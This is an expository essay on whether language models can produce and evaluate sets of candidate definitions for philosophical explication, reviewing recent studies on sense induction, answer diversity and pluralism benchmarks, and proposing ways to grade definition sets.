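*In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models could group sentences containing the same word by that word's sense. It compared their groups with labels that people had assigned from a dictionary. Neither these models nor two older specialised systems did better than putting every use of a word in one group. The Llama models tended to stray from the task after about 300 sentences.

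The scoring makes this result look worse for the models than it is. Suppose a word occurs ten times, nine times in a common sense and once in a rare one. Grouping all ten uses together scores 0.90 out of 1. A system that isolates the rare use but splits the common ones into groups of five and four scores only 0.71. An explicator would usually prefer the second result, because merging two groups is easy, while nobody can define a sense they have overlooked. The finding still shows that these models could not reproduce a dictionary's divisions in ordinary text, where most words keep to one main sense.

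It is easier to recognise which of several listed senses a word has in a sentence. *Inspicio* (2026) summarises studies in which larger models are more accurate at this, though even the strongest make mistakes with rare or subtle senses. Explication often depends on such senses, and Carnap himself overlooked the difference between the two senses of "confirm" for years.

*SemBench* (2026) gives a model the dictionary definition of one sense of a word. The model writes an example sentence for that sense, then writes a new definition based on the sentence. It succeeds if the new definition is closer to the original than to the definition of another sense of the same word. This test requires less precision than explication does. For example, "a business that deals with money" would pass as a definition of "bank" when the other sense is the edge of a river, even though it also covers insurers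 and pawnbrokers.

### Readings that models leave out

When a model gives only one reading of a term, it may be unable to produce the others, or it may just leave them out. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) distinguishes these possibilities for questions about databases. For instance, a company's "biggest customer" could be the one that spent the most or the one that placed the most orders. The researchers asked each model 120 ambiguous questions, then asked it about each reading it had missed in unambiguous words.

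A large part of the problem was that the models left out readings they could answer. They could answer 49% to 66% of the readings they had missed. Even when a model answered every unambiguous version of a question correctly, it gave all the readings of the original only 12% to 28% of the time. On 40 questions with a phrase that didn't specify which column or value it meant, the models could answer 48% to 56% of the readings they had left out.

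If the same is true of definitions, a model's answer to "define poverty" could greatly understate the range of definitions it can offer. The model might reply with an income threshold even if it could write a good definition based on what people lack when asked for one. But the person would need to know to ask. Databases are also a favourable case, because their columns limit the possible readings and a program can check each answer. There is no similar list of possible definitions of poverty.

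A test of whether models produce enough readings should also include questions with only one reading, since otherwise a model that always gives several would score well. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) includes 100 such questions. With GPT-5.5, all the methods it compares for recovering the set of answers did about equally well on these questions, with a sampling method slightly ahead of the more elaborate ones. A test of definitions could similarly include a term such as "prime number" and check whether the model gives a spurious second sense.

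### Whether models' answers are narrower than people's

Leaving out readings fits a broader pattern in open-ended tasks. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) measured how much of the range of human answers a model reaches. They collected human answers to a task, represented each as a point in a space where similar texts are close together, and counted an answer as reached if at least one model output fell within a fixed distance of it. They compared the model's coverage with that of a second, equally large group of human answers.

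The tasks were to think of unusual uses for common objects, to name words with unrelated meanings and to write Harry Potter fan fiction. The five models came from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families and were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The figures are the shares of human answers that the models reached. For example, if people suggest using a rope to lasso cattle, to lasso cows and steers, to make a swing and to wear as a belt, a model that suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash reaches three of the four human answers. Its suggestion of lassoing cattle matches the first two, and its swing matches the third.

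| Task | Models, average of two settings | Models, more random setting | Second human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | 35% | 50% | 89% |
| Unrelated words | 39% | 55% | 89% |
| Fan fiction | 47% | 53% | 89% |

The models missed unusual answers more often than typical ones. In the fan fiction, they covered passages with the official characters and settings more often than passages with outside characters or fragmentary prose. Larger models had no consistent advantage. Making the sampling more random widened the range of answers but also produced more that were unlike anything people had written. Pooling several models' answers helped less with each added model, and even the full pool covered fewer human answers than the second human group did.

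Training after the initial text-prediction stage seems to cause part of this narrowing. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) observe that it often concentrates a model's possible answers on a single dominant one. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) examined which answers disappear. They asked models from eight open families for the "best" or "most promising" approach to climate change, using 64 wordings repeated 50 times each, and compared versions from before and after this later training. They left "best" vague to see which interpretations the models would converge on.

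After the later training, models mentioned renewable energy far more often, and alternative economic systems and social or political approaches less. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher for the largest versions than for the small untuned ones. An odds ratio overstates the change in frequency when a topic is already common. If 10% of the small untuned models' answers mentioned renewable energy, 45 times the odds would mean about 83% of the largest models' answers did, an eightfold increase. Asking newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-5-Nano, to brainstorm before answering restored only some of the lost variety. A model specialised in climate questions came closest to the original range.

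Peter and colleagues compared models with other models rather than with people. Some of what training removes is also worth removing. Their prompts asked for one approach in one sentence, so each answer had to leave nearly everything out. The answers were narrow in that they were so similar when the question was repeated.

### How far this carries over to definitions

Variety helps make fan fiction worth reading, but a set of definitions is not better just because it is more varied. If a hundred people defined "species" without preparation, many of their definitions would be confused, and leaving those out would not be a flaw in a model's answers. The share of human answers that a model produces is therefore different from its coverage, which counts only defensible senses or definitions.

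*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) provides the closest evidence because it looks at valid answers. It found that frontier models tested in two domains often reduced a large set of these to a small standard subset. If models treat definitions similarly, they would keep repeating the textbook ones. For "species", they might give the biological concept in several wordings and the ecological one only when asked about niches. This is a reasonable expectation, but it would need testing on terms whose rival definitions are well documented.

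Whether a model increases the number of candidate definitions also depends on whom it replaces. In their review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani note that models can simulate a wider range of perspectives than any one person, but may still show less variety than a real group. A philosopher working alone could gain several candidates by asking a model, while a profession whose members all asked the same few models might end up with fewer than before. The results from pooling suggest that consulting several models would only partly solve this problem.

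### Arranging answers by the decisions behind them

In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to make a model produce a structured set of answers to open questions such as "Should we fear death?" They borrow the idea from statistics, where analysts repeat a study under every defensible way of handling the data and report how the result changes. A user of their system first chooses how to approach the question, perhaps by asking what death takes away or by starting from the experience of facing it. Each choice leads to further choices and eventually to a position. The user may also have to choose whether "fear" means terror, dread or sober recognition. Explication starts by separating senses in this way.

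Claude Sonnet 4.6 does all the work, in a loop:

1. A generating agent writes the whole structure as a computer program. Every option that the user sees has a matching hidden step, an instruction for how the argument should develop if the user picks that option.
2. A checking agent runs six checks on the options, steps and questions.
3. A repair agent rewrites whatever failed. A repair can cause new failures. Making a vague step more specific, for example, may commit the user to more than the option stated.

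| Check | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unambiguity | A step has only one plausible result, apart from minor variations |
| Faithfulness | A step does what its option states and nothing more |
| Distinctness | The checker can match each option to its own step, and each step to its option |
| Consistency | No option contradicts the user's earlier choices |
| Completeness | The checker cannot think of a plausible option that is missing |
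| Question continuity | The checker cannot think of a very plausible but different next question |

A philosophy question leads on average to 60 decisions and 140 answers, with roughly three options per decision. An explicator working by hand checks for distinctness by discarding candidates that differ only in wording, and for completeness by looking for missing ones.

The completeness check uses the same model to propose the options and to judge whether any are missing, so the check will miss any option the model never generates. Models tend to miss unusual answers, at least in the tasks that Yang and colleagues studied. Checking with a different model might catch some of these, and checking against a list of positions from the philosophical literature would probably catch more.

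Ye and colleagues adjusted the prompts and checks in repeated conversations with a philosophy professor, an AI alignment researcher and a poet. Afterwards the checks agreed with the expert's verdict on 91% of the written test cases set aside for testing. This shows that a model can learn to apply one person's standards to new cases. The significance of the figure depends on the mix of cases, since a checker that passed everything would score 90% if nine in ten deserved to pass. Each field also had only one expert. Pairs of philosophers in the Counterexample Game often disagreed about whether a counterexample was valid, so a second professor might well have rejected some verdicts that the first endorsed.

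### What people did with the structured answers

Ye and colleagues tried the system with 15 students, five in each of three fields. The philosophy students spent up to 20 minutes developing a position with ChatGPT (which then offered GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.2) and wrote a short essay. They then spent up to 20 minutes exploring the multiverse for their question before revising the essay.

| Question | What changed in the essay |
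|---|---|
| Is being happy different from thinking you are happy? | The argument stayed the same, with two open questions added at the end |
| Are you genuinely choosing if someone can predict all your choices? | A genuine choice now also requires deliberation |
| Without struggle, what is left to admire in a person? | Struggle now informs admiration, where before it was one factor among many |
| Should we fear death? | The answer stayed the same, but the essay now separates several readings of the question and gives a further reason |
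| Is being identical different from being indistinguishable? | The answer changed from yes to no |

The essay on death is the most relevant to explication. Its author realised that people who seemed to disagree were answering different questions, such as whether fearing death is rational and whether that fear improves how we live. The essay on choice added a condition to the definition of "genuine choice".

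A larger revision was not necessarily a better one. The student who reversed their answer about identity argued that two coins always differ in some property, if only in where they are. In 1952 the philosopher Max Black challenged that view by imagining a universe containing only two exactly similar spheres. Each sphere is the same distance from the other, so their locations don't tell them apart, yet there are two. Someone persuaded by Black would think the student's first answer was right.

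Some students found the amount of material a burden. The student who wrote about happiness found the multiverse "overwhelming", though it also gave them more ideas. The one who wrote about identity worried about "losing the plot" but found it very helpful in the end. In the poetry group, one student felt cluttered and learned nothing from either system. Of the five who wrote instructions for how an AI system should answer a controversial request, three became more confident in their views and two became less confident. One of those two said this was because they had greater clarity.

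Everyone used the ordinary method first and the multiverse second, so the study cannot show how much of the revision was due to the multiverse. People often improve an essay when they return to it, and these students had their first draft in front of them and another 20 minutes to think. Ye and colleagues reply that the philosophy students had all reached a natural stopping point with ChatGPT. That makes it less likely that more time with ChatGPT would have had the same effect, but returning to the draft could still explain some of the revision. The two systems also used models from different companies, and the multiverse supplied far more text. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of the generated content, the checks and the interface.

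It would help to reverse the order for half the participants and to add a group that used ChatGPT in both sessions. Another group could receive the multiverse's answers as a plain list, to show whether the structure matters or only the number of answers. Philosophers could rate the essays without knowing how the students had produced them.

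## Judging a set of candidate definitions

Judging a set of definitions takes more than judging each one separately. The definitions may all be sound but express the same idea, or they may differ widely but leave a reader with no way to choose between them. There is no standard method for judging such sets, but parts of one exist. Cordes (2017), in *The constituents of an explication*, supplies terms for assessing and comparing explications. Wu and Bodhwani, in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, define two measures for sets of viewpoints on contested questions. Engineers who pursue several goals at once have ways of comparing sets of designs.

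The table arranges these parts into a procedure. Its right-hand column and the worked examples below extend the parts to definitions. This extension is a proposal rather than an established method.

| Step | What already exists | What is new for definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grade each definition | Cordes's grades and kinds of alternative | Fixing the criteria before anyone sees the definitions |
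| 2. Grade the set | Wu and Bodhwani's coverage and validity | Matching definitions, and reviewing good ones that the list lacks |
| 3. Remove dominated candidates | Dominance and the hypervolume indicator | Scoring candidates on Carnap's requirements |
| 4. Test the trade-off statement | Nothing ready-made | Asking readers to pick a definition for a stated purpose |

### Grading each definition

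The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which follows Cordes here, divides an explication into six parts. They are the old expression, the language it belongs to, the new expression, its language, the criteria that the new expression has to meet, and the act that gives it a meaning, usually a definition. The criteria belong to the particular case, and Cordes keeps them apart from Carnap's general requirements. The grades depend on them:

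- An explication is adequate if the explicator can prove that it meets every criterion.
- It is inadequate if someone can prove that it fails one.
- It is adequate on probation if some criteria remain undecided and it provably meets all the others.
- It is consequentially adequate if it provably meets every criterion stated within the new language, even if criteria about that language remain undecided.

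The encyclopedia suggests two criteria for "planet". Planets must be celestial bodies, and most of the planetary laws that astronomers discovered before 1990 must still hold. The 2006 definition begins with the words "a celestial body", so it meets the first criterion. Checking the laws takes more work. Until someone has done it, the definition is both consequentially adequate and adequate on probation. If most of the laws failed, it would be inadequate.

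A model that writes both the criteria and the definition can make them fit, most easily by repeating the criterion as the definition. For instance, it can stipulate that ordered pairs are equal exactly when their components are. According to the encyclopedia, this is acceptable in some cases, but critics can often fault it as unfruitful because nothing follows beyond the criteria. Whoever grades the definitions should therefore fix the criteria in advance.

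Even an adequate definition can be useless. Suppose someone defines a species as any group of organisms with a two-word Latin name. This meets the criterion that every species biologists now recognise should count as one, but it doesn't help a taxonomist decide which groups deserve a name. The encyclopedia treats exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity as external measures, and a definition that passes every internal test can still do badly on them.

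For comparing explications of the same explicandum, the encyclopedia distinguishes four kinds of alternative. It does not itself sort these examples.

| Kind of alternative | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | The language of the new concept | Defining calculable functions by lambda expressions or by machines |
| Lexical | The new expression | "E confirms H", or "E confirms H more than E′ confirms H′" |
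| Criterial | The criteria | Requiring equal false positive rates or equal predictive value |
| Introductory | The definition | Kuratowski's and Wiener's ordered pairs |

Cordes illustrates criterial alternatives with definitions of gender. One explicator may require that the gender a definition assigns to a person usually match the answer that person gives when asked. Another may require that male and female be the only possible values. Some definitions might meet both requirements, so explicators with different criteria may still choose the same definition.

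A grader can use these labels to decide what to check. If two definitions meet the same criteria, as Kuratowski's and Wiener's do, offering both is useful only if they differ in some other way that matters to a user. If the criteria differ, the grader must judge each definition by its own criteria and ask whether anyone needs a concept that meets them. Otherwise, a definition nobody needs could pass because its criteria were weak. Definitions that start from different senses of the term, such as firmness and increase of firmness, are not alternatives and belong under separate headings.

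### Coverage and set validity

The next step compares the set with a reference list of defensible senses or definitions. Let R be the list and M the distinct entries in the set, once the grader has removed paraphrases. Then

coverage = |M ∩ R| / |R| and set validity = |M ∩ R| / |M|,

where M ∩ R contains the entries that match the list in meaning, whatever their wording. Wu and Bodhwani call the second measure simply "validity".

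Suppose reviewers have accepted six definitions of "species" and a model offers five:

- populations that interbreed and are reproductively isolated from others
- groups whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders
- the smallest groups with a shared ancestry that biologists can tell apart
- lineages that occupy their own niche
- groups with a two-word Latin name

The entry about breeding with outsiders paraphrases the one about interbreeding, so there are four distinct entries. Three of them match the list, so coverage is 3/6 and set validity is 3/4. If the grader counted the paraphrase separately, set validity would rise to 4/5, and a model could improve its score by repeating itself.

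Suppose another model pads its answer to twelve distinct definitions, five of which match. Its coverage is 5/6 and its set validity is 5/12. A plain average gives both sets 0.625. The harmonic mean, which is lowered more by a low score on either measure, gives 0.60 for the short set and 0.56 for the long one. Which set is better depends on the reader. A taxonomist who can quickly dismiss a bad definition gains two good ones by reading six more bad ones, while a student may not be able to tell the good definitions from the bad. Reporting both measures and the size of the set is therefore more useful than reporting either average.

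For open-ended writing, *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* measures both how much of the range of human answers a model covers and how often its outputs stay within that range. The second measure would be a bad substitute for set validity, because a good new definition may differ from anything people have written. A human comparison would still help with judging coverage, since 3/6 looks less poor if a specialist working alone covers only four of the six.

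A candidate definition also has to match a concept's whole combination of elements, not just some of them. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, where they treat each sentence of a book review as one aspect of an opinion, and the mixture of aspects in a review as a perspective. They found that some models came close to covering the range of aspects, though rarer aspects remained underrepresented. A single definition of "species" that requires interbreeding, shared ancestry and a separate niche contains an element of each main concept but matches none of them. For example, it excludes the bdelloid rotifers, which the ecological and phylogenetic concepts can both classify.

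### Who supplies the reference list

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) introduced Overton pluralism, the goal of giving the whole range of reasonable answers. The paper counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Although popularity may be enough to qualify a political viewpoint, a definition should qualify only if it serves a purpose.

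Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built their reference lists from people's votes. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, who each answered three of 60 questions in their own words and voted on other participants' answers. An algorithm grouped people who had voted alike, and each group stood for one viewpoint. Participants also rated how well the answers of eight models represented their own view. A model covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5. The models, all from 2024 or 2025, had an average coverage of 0.39. Coverage rose to 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it. The benchmark does not measure set validity, so adding views nobody holds to an answer would not directly lower its score.

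Poole-Dayan and colleagues also offer a version of the score that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. On gun control they found six viewpoints, the largest held by 61% of participants. An answer that covered only that viewpoint and one held by 5% would score 0.33 without weights and about 0.66 with them. If definitions were weighted this way, a model could score well by giving little beyond the textbook answer.

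For a technical term, specialists can compile the list from the literature. If two of them do this separately, they can estimate how many definitions they have missed with a method ecologists use to count animals. If one finds five definitions, the other finds four, and three appear on both lists, the estimated total is 5 × 4 / 3, or about 6.7. They have found six between them, so at least one more probably exists. The true total may well be higher than the estimate, because the method assumes independent searches and both specialists are likely to find the well-known definitions.

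A list also needs a record of its origins. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to note who proposed each viewpoint, who validated it and where the validators disagreed. They add that even a diverse group of raters cannot reveal an omission if nobody shows them the missing view, so compilers should look for views that models commonly leave out.

In the lists of perspectives used in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026), a language model wrote most of the entries and people then reviewed them. Coverage of such a list therefore partly measures whether one model produces the same ideas as another. More than half of the original lists contained duplicates. Fu and colleagues used another model to make sure that every list had at least five distinct entries, but after cleaning about one in eleven lists still contained duplicates. A duplicate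 lowers the score of a model that states each idea once. If a list of six contains the same definition twice, a set with all five distinct definitions covers only 5/6 of it.

Sometimes a model produces a good definition that the list lacks. The definition then counts as unsupported, so it lowers set validity and adds nothing to coverage. This could easily have happened to "E raises the probability of H" if someone had listed the senses of "confirm" in 1950 and included only high probability. Reviewers should therefore check every unmatched entry, from every model and from people, without knowing its source. If they check only one model's entries, the list will gradually come to resemble that model's output. When they accept an entry, they should add it to the list and rescore every set. In the species example, replacing the definition about Latin names with a good fourth definition would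 change coverage from 3/6 to 4/7 and set validity from 3/4 to 4/4. Coverage for a rival set with three matches would drop from 3/6 to 3/7.

The review has to be strict enough to reject or change candidates. For example, in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), language models drafted clinical dilemmas and checked them for plausibility. Physicians then rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed and edited almost half of those they kept.

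### How training for coverage leads to padding

Fu and colleagues trained small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, to give several perspectives on social situations. Most of the reward was for matching perspectives on a reference list, and a smaller part was for keeping the perspectives distinct. When they removed the reward for distinctness from a model with 3 billion parameters, its answers kept growing longer after about the 20th training step but did not improve. On situations with five reference perspectives, its matching score was 53.9, compared with 54.6 when the reward was in place, and its distinctness score fell from 97.7 to 91.4. Weighting distinctness as heavily as matching raised the distinctness score to 99.0 but lowered the matching score to 43.7.

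However, their reward included nothing like set validity, so it did not penalize the model for offering a perspective that was distinct from the others but indefensible.

Paraphrases cause problems in matching as well as in the set itself. If a program links each output to the most similar reference, several outputs can be linked to the same one. Fu and colleagues accepted a pair only if each sentence was the other's best match and the two were similar enough, and then removed both from further matching. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter model without this rule, its matching score was 39.4 instead of 54.6. They also masked words from the question, since shared wording made different perspectives look alike.

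Two definitions of one term can have very similar wording and still define different concepts. "E confirms H if P(H | E) > b" defines firmness, while "E confirms H if P(H | E) > P(H)" defines increase of firmness. Looking for a case that the two definitions classify differently is a safer test for paraphrase than comparing their wording. For example, if a test result makes an infection less probable but leaves its probability above b, the result confirms the infection under the first definition but not the second.

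### Removing dominated candidates

After removing paraphrases and indefensible entries, a grader can check whether any remaining candidate is simply worse than another. Suppose four candidates have these scores, from 0 to 1, on two of Carnap's requirements:

| Candidate | Similarity | Fruitfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.9 |

B beats C on both requirements and so dominates it. No other candidate dominates another. If similarity has a weight of w and fruitfulness a weight of 1 − w, a candidate's total is

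w × similarity + (1 − w) × fruitfulness.

D has the highest total when w is below 0.40, B when w is between 0.40 and about 0.57, and A when w is above that, while C never has the highest total. *Broadening Explication* (Österblom, 2025) discusses the relative importance of the criteria for explication, but Carnap supplied no weights and readers will weight the criteria differently. The two values of w at which the highest-scoring candidate changes are therefore more useful to them than any single total, because they show which priorities lead to which choice.

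The grader should be careful about discarding C. It may be simpler than B, since these scores do not measure simplicity, and a difference of 0.1 may be smaller than the usual disagreement between graders. The grader also should not discard a candidate just because no weighting gives it the highest total. A candidate E with scores of 0.7 and 0.5 would never have the highest total, but no other candidate dominates it. Someone who required a similarity of at least 0.65 and then wanted as much fruitfulness as possible would choose E over A.

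Chandak and colleagues applied a similar rule when they built their clinical dilemmas. Each case offers two treatments, neither of which is allowed to be better on all four values: autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm, and justice. In one case, an involuntary psychiatric hold benefits the patient and avoids harm but violates autonomy and justice.

The same rule exposes straw candidates. If one definition dominates all the others, the set offers only one real answer. But a straw candidate can avoid being dominated if it scores well on one requirement and terribly on the other, say 0.95 and 0.05. To detect this, the grader can replace each rival with the best published version of the same idea. If Mayr's definition scores far higher than the model's careless version of the biological species concept, the comparison was unfair.

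The hypervolume indicator, which Eckart Zitzler and Lothar Thiele introduced in the late 1990s for optimisation with several goals, sums up a whole set in one number. Plot similarity on the horizontal axis and fruitfulness on the vertical. The rectangle between a candidate and the origin contains every pair of scores that the candidate equals or beats. The hypervolume is the area that all the rectangles cover together. Here D sets the height as far as 0.3, B from there to 0.6, and A from there to 0.9, which gives

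(0.3 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.57.

C adds nothing, because its rectangle lies inside B's. With C removed, B adds 0.12, A adds 0.09 and D adds 0.06. With C included, B would seem to add only 0.06, because C covers half the area that would otherwise be lost without B. Anyone calculating what each member contributes should therefore remove dominated candidates first.

These areas are meaningful only if the sizes of the scores are meaningful. A similarity of 0.9 is meaningful if the definition agrees with existing usage in 90 of 100 test cases. But if the graders have only ranked the candidates, any numbers in the same order are equally good. For example, taking the square root of every score leaves the rankings unchanged. But A then adds about 0.10 and B only 0.07, which reverses their order, and the turning points move to weights of about 0.33 and 0.62. B still dominates C, because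 dominance depends only on the rankings.

Hypervolume also doesn't measure differences in what the definitions apply to. Two species concepts might receive identical scores and still classify many organisms differently, but including both would give the same hypervolume as including only one, so hypervolume can supplement coverage but cannot replace it.

### Testing the trade-off statement

A set of definitions may pass all these checks and still come with a trade-off statement that nobody can use. The direct test is to give readers the statement and a purpose it doesn't mention, then ask them to pick a definition. If the statement mentioned the purpose, readers could just look up the answer. For example, if the statement explains that the biological species concept depends on interbreeding, a reader classifying an asexual animal should know to avoid that concept.

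Suppose 30 readers choose among three definitions for one purpose, and 24 pick the one that specialists recommend while three pick each of the others. Then 80% of the readers are right, and two readers chosen at random agree about 65% of the time. Both figures are necessary because all 30 readers might agree on the wrong definition. A comparison group is also necessary, and it should see the definitions without the statement. If 24 of 30 people in that group also choose correctly, the statement has not helped. The specialists should make their recommendation independently of whoever wrote the statement. If they disagree with each other, either the purpose is too vague or more than one answer is acceptable.

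This test catches vague trade-offs. Someone who has to classify fossils, for example, cannot tell from "more flexible but less rigorous" which definition to use.

Perfect agreement is too much to expect. Chandak and colleagues had eight physicians label whether each treatment in their dilemmas promoted, violated or left unaffected each of four values. Pairs of physicians gave the same label only 59% of the time. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician thought the treatment left a value unaffected while the other thought it promoted or violated that value, so they seldom disagreed about the direction. If readers of definitions are similar, a trade-off statement should cover the purposes the choice doesn't affect as well as those it does.

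### Checking model judges against people

Specialists could not carry out all these steps for thousands of sets, so researchers will want to use model judges for much of the work. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists several known biases of such judges. Their ratings may favour an answer because of its position, and they favour the judge's own outputs. They also favour longer answers more strongly than people's ratings do, which rewards padding.

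In an early evaluation, *Modular Pluralism* (2024) had five people and GPT-4 judge which of two answers was more pluralistic. Agreement among the people was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47. Both the people and GPT-4 preferred the paper's system, which combines several models, to its strongest competitor, but its advantage in win rate was 45.8% with the people and only 16.5% with GPT-4. Such comparisons also don't show how many defensible views either answer left out.

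More recent benchmarks check the views one by one. PluralEval, which *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* credits to Mundada and colleagues (2026), divides people's discussions into single opinions, groups similar ones and uses a model to judge which groups a response expresses.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested their model judge most thoroughly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro what a participant had written and that person's ratings of other models' answers, then had it predict the person's rating of a new answer. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Using the average of the person's other ratings as the prediction was off by 0.70 points, so the judge was only slightly better than a method that doesn't use the new answer's text.

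They also report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' coverage scores from people and from the judge. But each comparison replaced the human ratings for only one model and kept them for the other seven, so the two rankings were bound to be similar. Comparing the published human and predicted scores for all eight models directly gives a correlation of only about 0.26. Much of the discrepancy comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and the judge ranked first. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. Eight models with similar scores are too few for a precise estimate, but these results do not justify letting the judge rank models by itself.

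Padding a set with extra candidates makes it harder to judge. Fu and colleagues tested whether four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters could match paraphrased perspectives to the originals, counting an answer as correct only if every match was right. When there were no more candidates than references, the best model succeeded 95% of the time. When there were at least as many candidates as references, the best two reached only 60%, and one model fell from 92% to 11%. A specialised similarity program did better, at 99% and 87% respectively, although its settings seem to have been chosen using the same test. Today's largest models would probably do better, but a check of a judge should still include sets that are longer than the reference list.

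Judges may also prefer an answer that takes one stance. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models' coverage of viewpoints with how much political slant people had seen in them in an earlier study. The models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41, though with so few models this could easily be chance. They point out that an answer can seem neutral by giving one centrist view and leaving out the rest. A judge asked which treatment of "species" is clearest or most balanced might likewise reward a single confident definition. It is better to ask a judge whether a particular definition is present and whether it is defensible.

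Asking the same judge repeatedly will not reveal how far specialists disagree. Chandak and colleagues put each of 50 dilemmas to 12 models ten times. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas. But when 25 physicians voted, neither option won more than 70% of the votes in 24 of the dilemmas. A judge that always accepts a borderline definition may be just as misleading about how far specialists agree on it.

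Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking automated judges against people, particularly on perspectives unfamiliar to the judge. For definitions, the sample used in this check should also include sets with known faults, such as the twelve-entry answer about species, a set with a hidden paraphrase and one with a straw rival. A judge that rates the twelve-entry set as more valid than the shorter one should not be used, no matter how often it agrees with people on ordinary sets.

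## Whether an AI system should return one definition or several

Someone who asks a language model for a definition usually expects only one. Several definitions, even carefully checked ones, may not help a person who needs a quick answer. But a person given only one may adopt it without realizing that the term could reasonably be defined in other ways. Which risk is greater depends on the term and on how the person will use the answer.

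### Reasons to return several

The main reason to return several definitions is that it lets people choose the purpose themselves. If a model defines poverty only as an income below 60% of the national median, that definition measures people's standing relative to others, but a charity worker may have wanted to know who cannot afford food. The model could instead ask what the definition is for and then give one, which works for people who know their purpose. But others discover which purposes matter to them only when they see definitions that serve different ones. Ye and colleagues worry similarly that assistants that tailor answers to a user profile may leave out ideas the user does not yet know they want.

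A set of definitions can also expose hidden assumptions. In an example from Ye and colleagues, someone asks whether we should fear death, and the model replies that the fear is not useful. This answers an easier question, about usefulness, without checking what the person meant. But Ye and colleagues also criticise plain lists. A survey of what Epicurus and Thomas Nagel thought about death does not explain why the two disagree or whether an important view is missing. The benefit therefore comes more from stating the trade-offs than from the number of definitions, and a single definition with its assumptions stated would provide a good part of it.

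The remaining argument for returning several definitions is that an early mistake does less damage. Suppose an AI agent defines "deception" at the start of a project, labels 10,000 conversations by that definition, trains a detector on the labels and reports how often other models deceive people. If the definition wrongly excludes misleading true statements, so do the labels, the detector and the reported rate. Keeping two alternative definitions helps only if someone later checks the results against them. Nobody can do this for every term, since five terms with three definitions each give 243 combinations. A more realistic approach is to keep the original conversations, so that others can relabel them, and to recheck the conclusion for the one or two terms most likely to change it.

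### Chang's benefits when one model writes every candidate

In *Is Water H2O?* (2012), Hasok Chang argues that science should maintain rival systems. His central case is phlogiston. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things release this substance. Antoine Lavoisier explained burning by oxygen instead, and Chang thinks chemists gave up phlogiston too soon. *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch 2015) lists the benefits Chang expects from plurality. The first four in the table come from tolerating rival systems, and the last three come from interaction among them. The right-hand column applies them to definitions, which is a loose analogy because Chang's systems include whole ways of doing research.

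| Benefit | What it means in science | Does it survive if one model writes every definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging bets | Other lines of inquiry remain if one fails | Partly, since the definitions may share a flaw |
| Division of domain | Physicists use classical mechanics for some problems and quantum mechanics for others | Yes |
| Different aims | No single system meets every need | Yes, for the aims the model includes |
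| Multiple satisfaction | Abundance is welcome in itself | Barely, since each extra definition takes time to read |
| Integration | Researchers combine several systems | Yes |
| Co-optation | One system borrows another's results | Barely, since drafting definitions produces few results to borrow |
| Competition | Rivals try to outdo one another, ideally before a wide audience | Only if others criticise the definitions |

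The benefits of tolerance depend mostly on the definitions themselves, so it matters little who wrote them. Hedging is an exception, because it works less well when the definitions share flaws. Suppose each of three definitions has a 20% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, all three definitions are flawed only 0.8% of the time. But if half of each definition's risk comes from an assumption they all share, all three are flawed about 10% of the time.

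Interaction requires people who seriously pursue different ideas. In 1783 Joseph Priestley, who believed in phlogiston, heated an oxide of lead in a container of hydrogen, which he took to be phlogiston. The volume of gas fell, as though the lead had absorbed it. This was a serious problem for Lavoisier until he concluded that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, and that the missing hydrogen had combined with oxygen from the lead oxide. Priestley's belief in phlogiston had led him to a result that his rival had to explain. A model that drafts three definitions in one reply has not spent years testing any of them. Specialists, or different models acting as critics, could restore some of the competition.

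Kusch disputes Chang's history, arguing that chemists had strong reasons to prefer Lavoisier's views, including reasons to trust his work, and that the phlogiston theories never formed a single system. Richard Kirwan, whose phlogiston theory was perhaps the best developed of the late 1780s, gave it up in 1791 because he knew of no decisive experiment for one of its main claims. If Kusch is right, the episode supports tolerating rival theories for a time but not indefinitely. Likewise, a definition should be dropped from a set of several when its supporters can no longer name a purpose it serves best.

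### Reasons to return one

Listing several definitions can be a way to avoid commitment. If a model gives six definitions of "consent" without ranking them, its answer can hardly be wrong, but it is little help to a nurse who has to decide whether a drowsy patient has consented to surgery. A list can still involve commitment if each definition comes with a claim that might be false, such as that it is the best definition for patients whose awareness varies from hour to hour.

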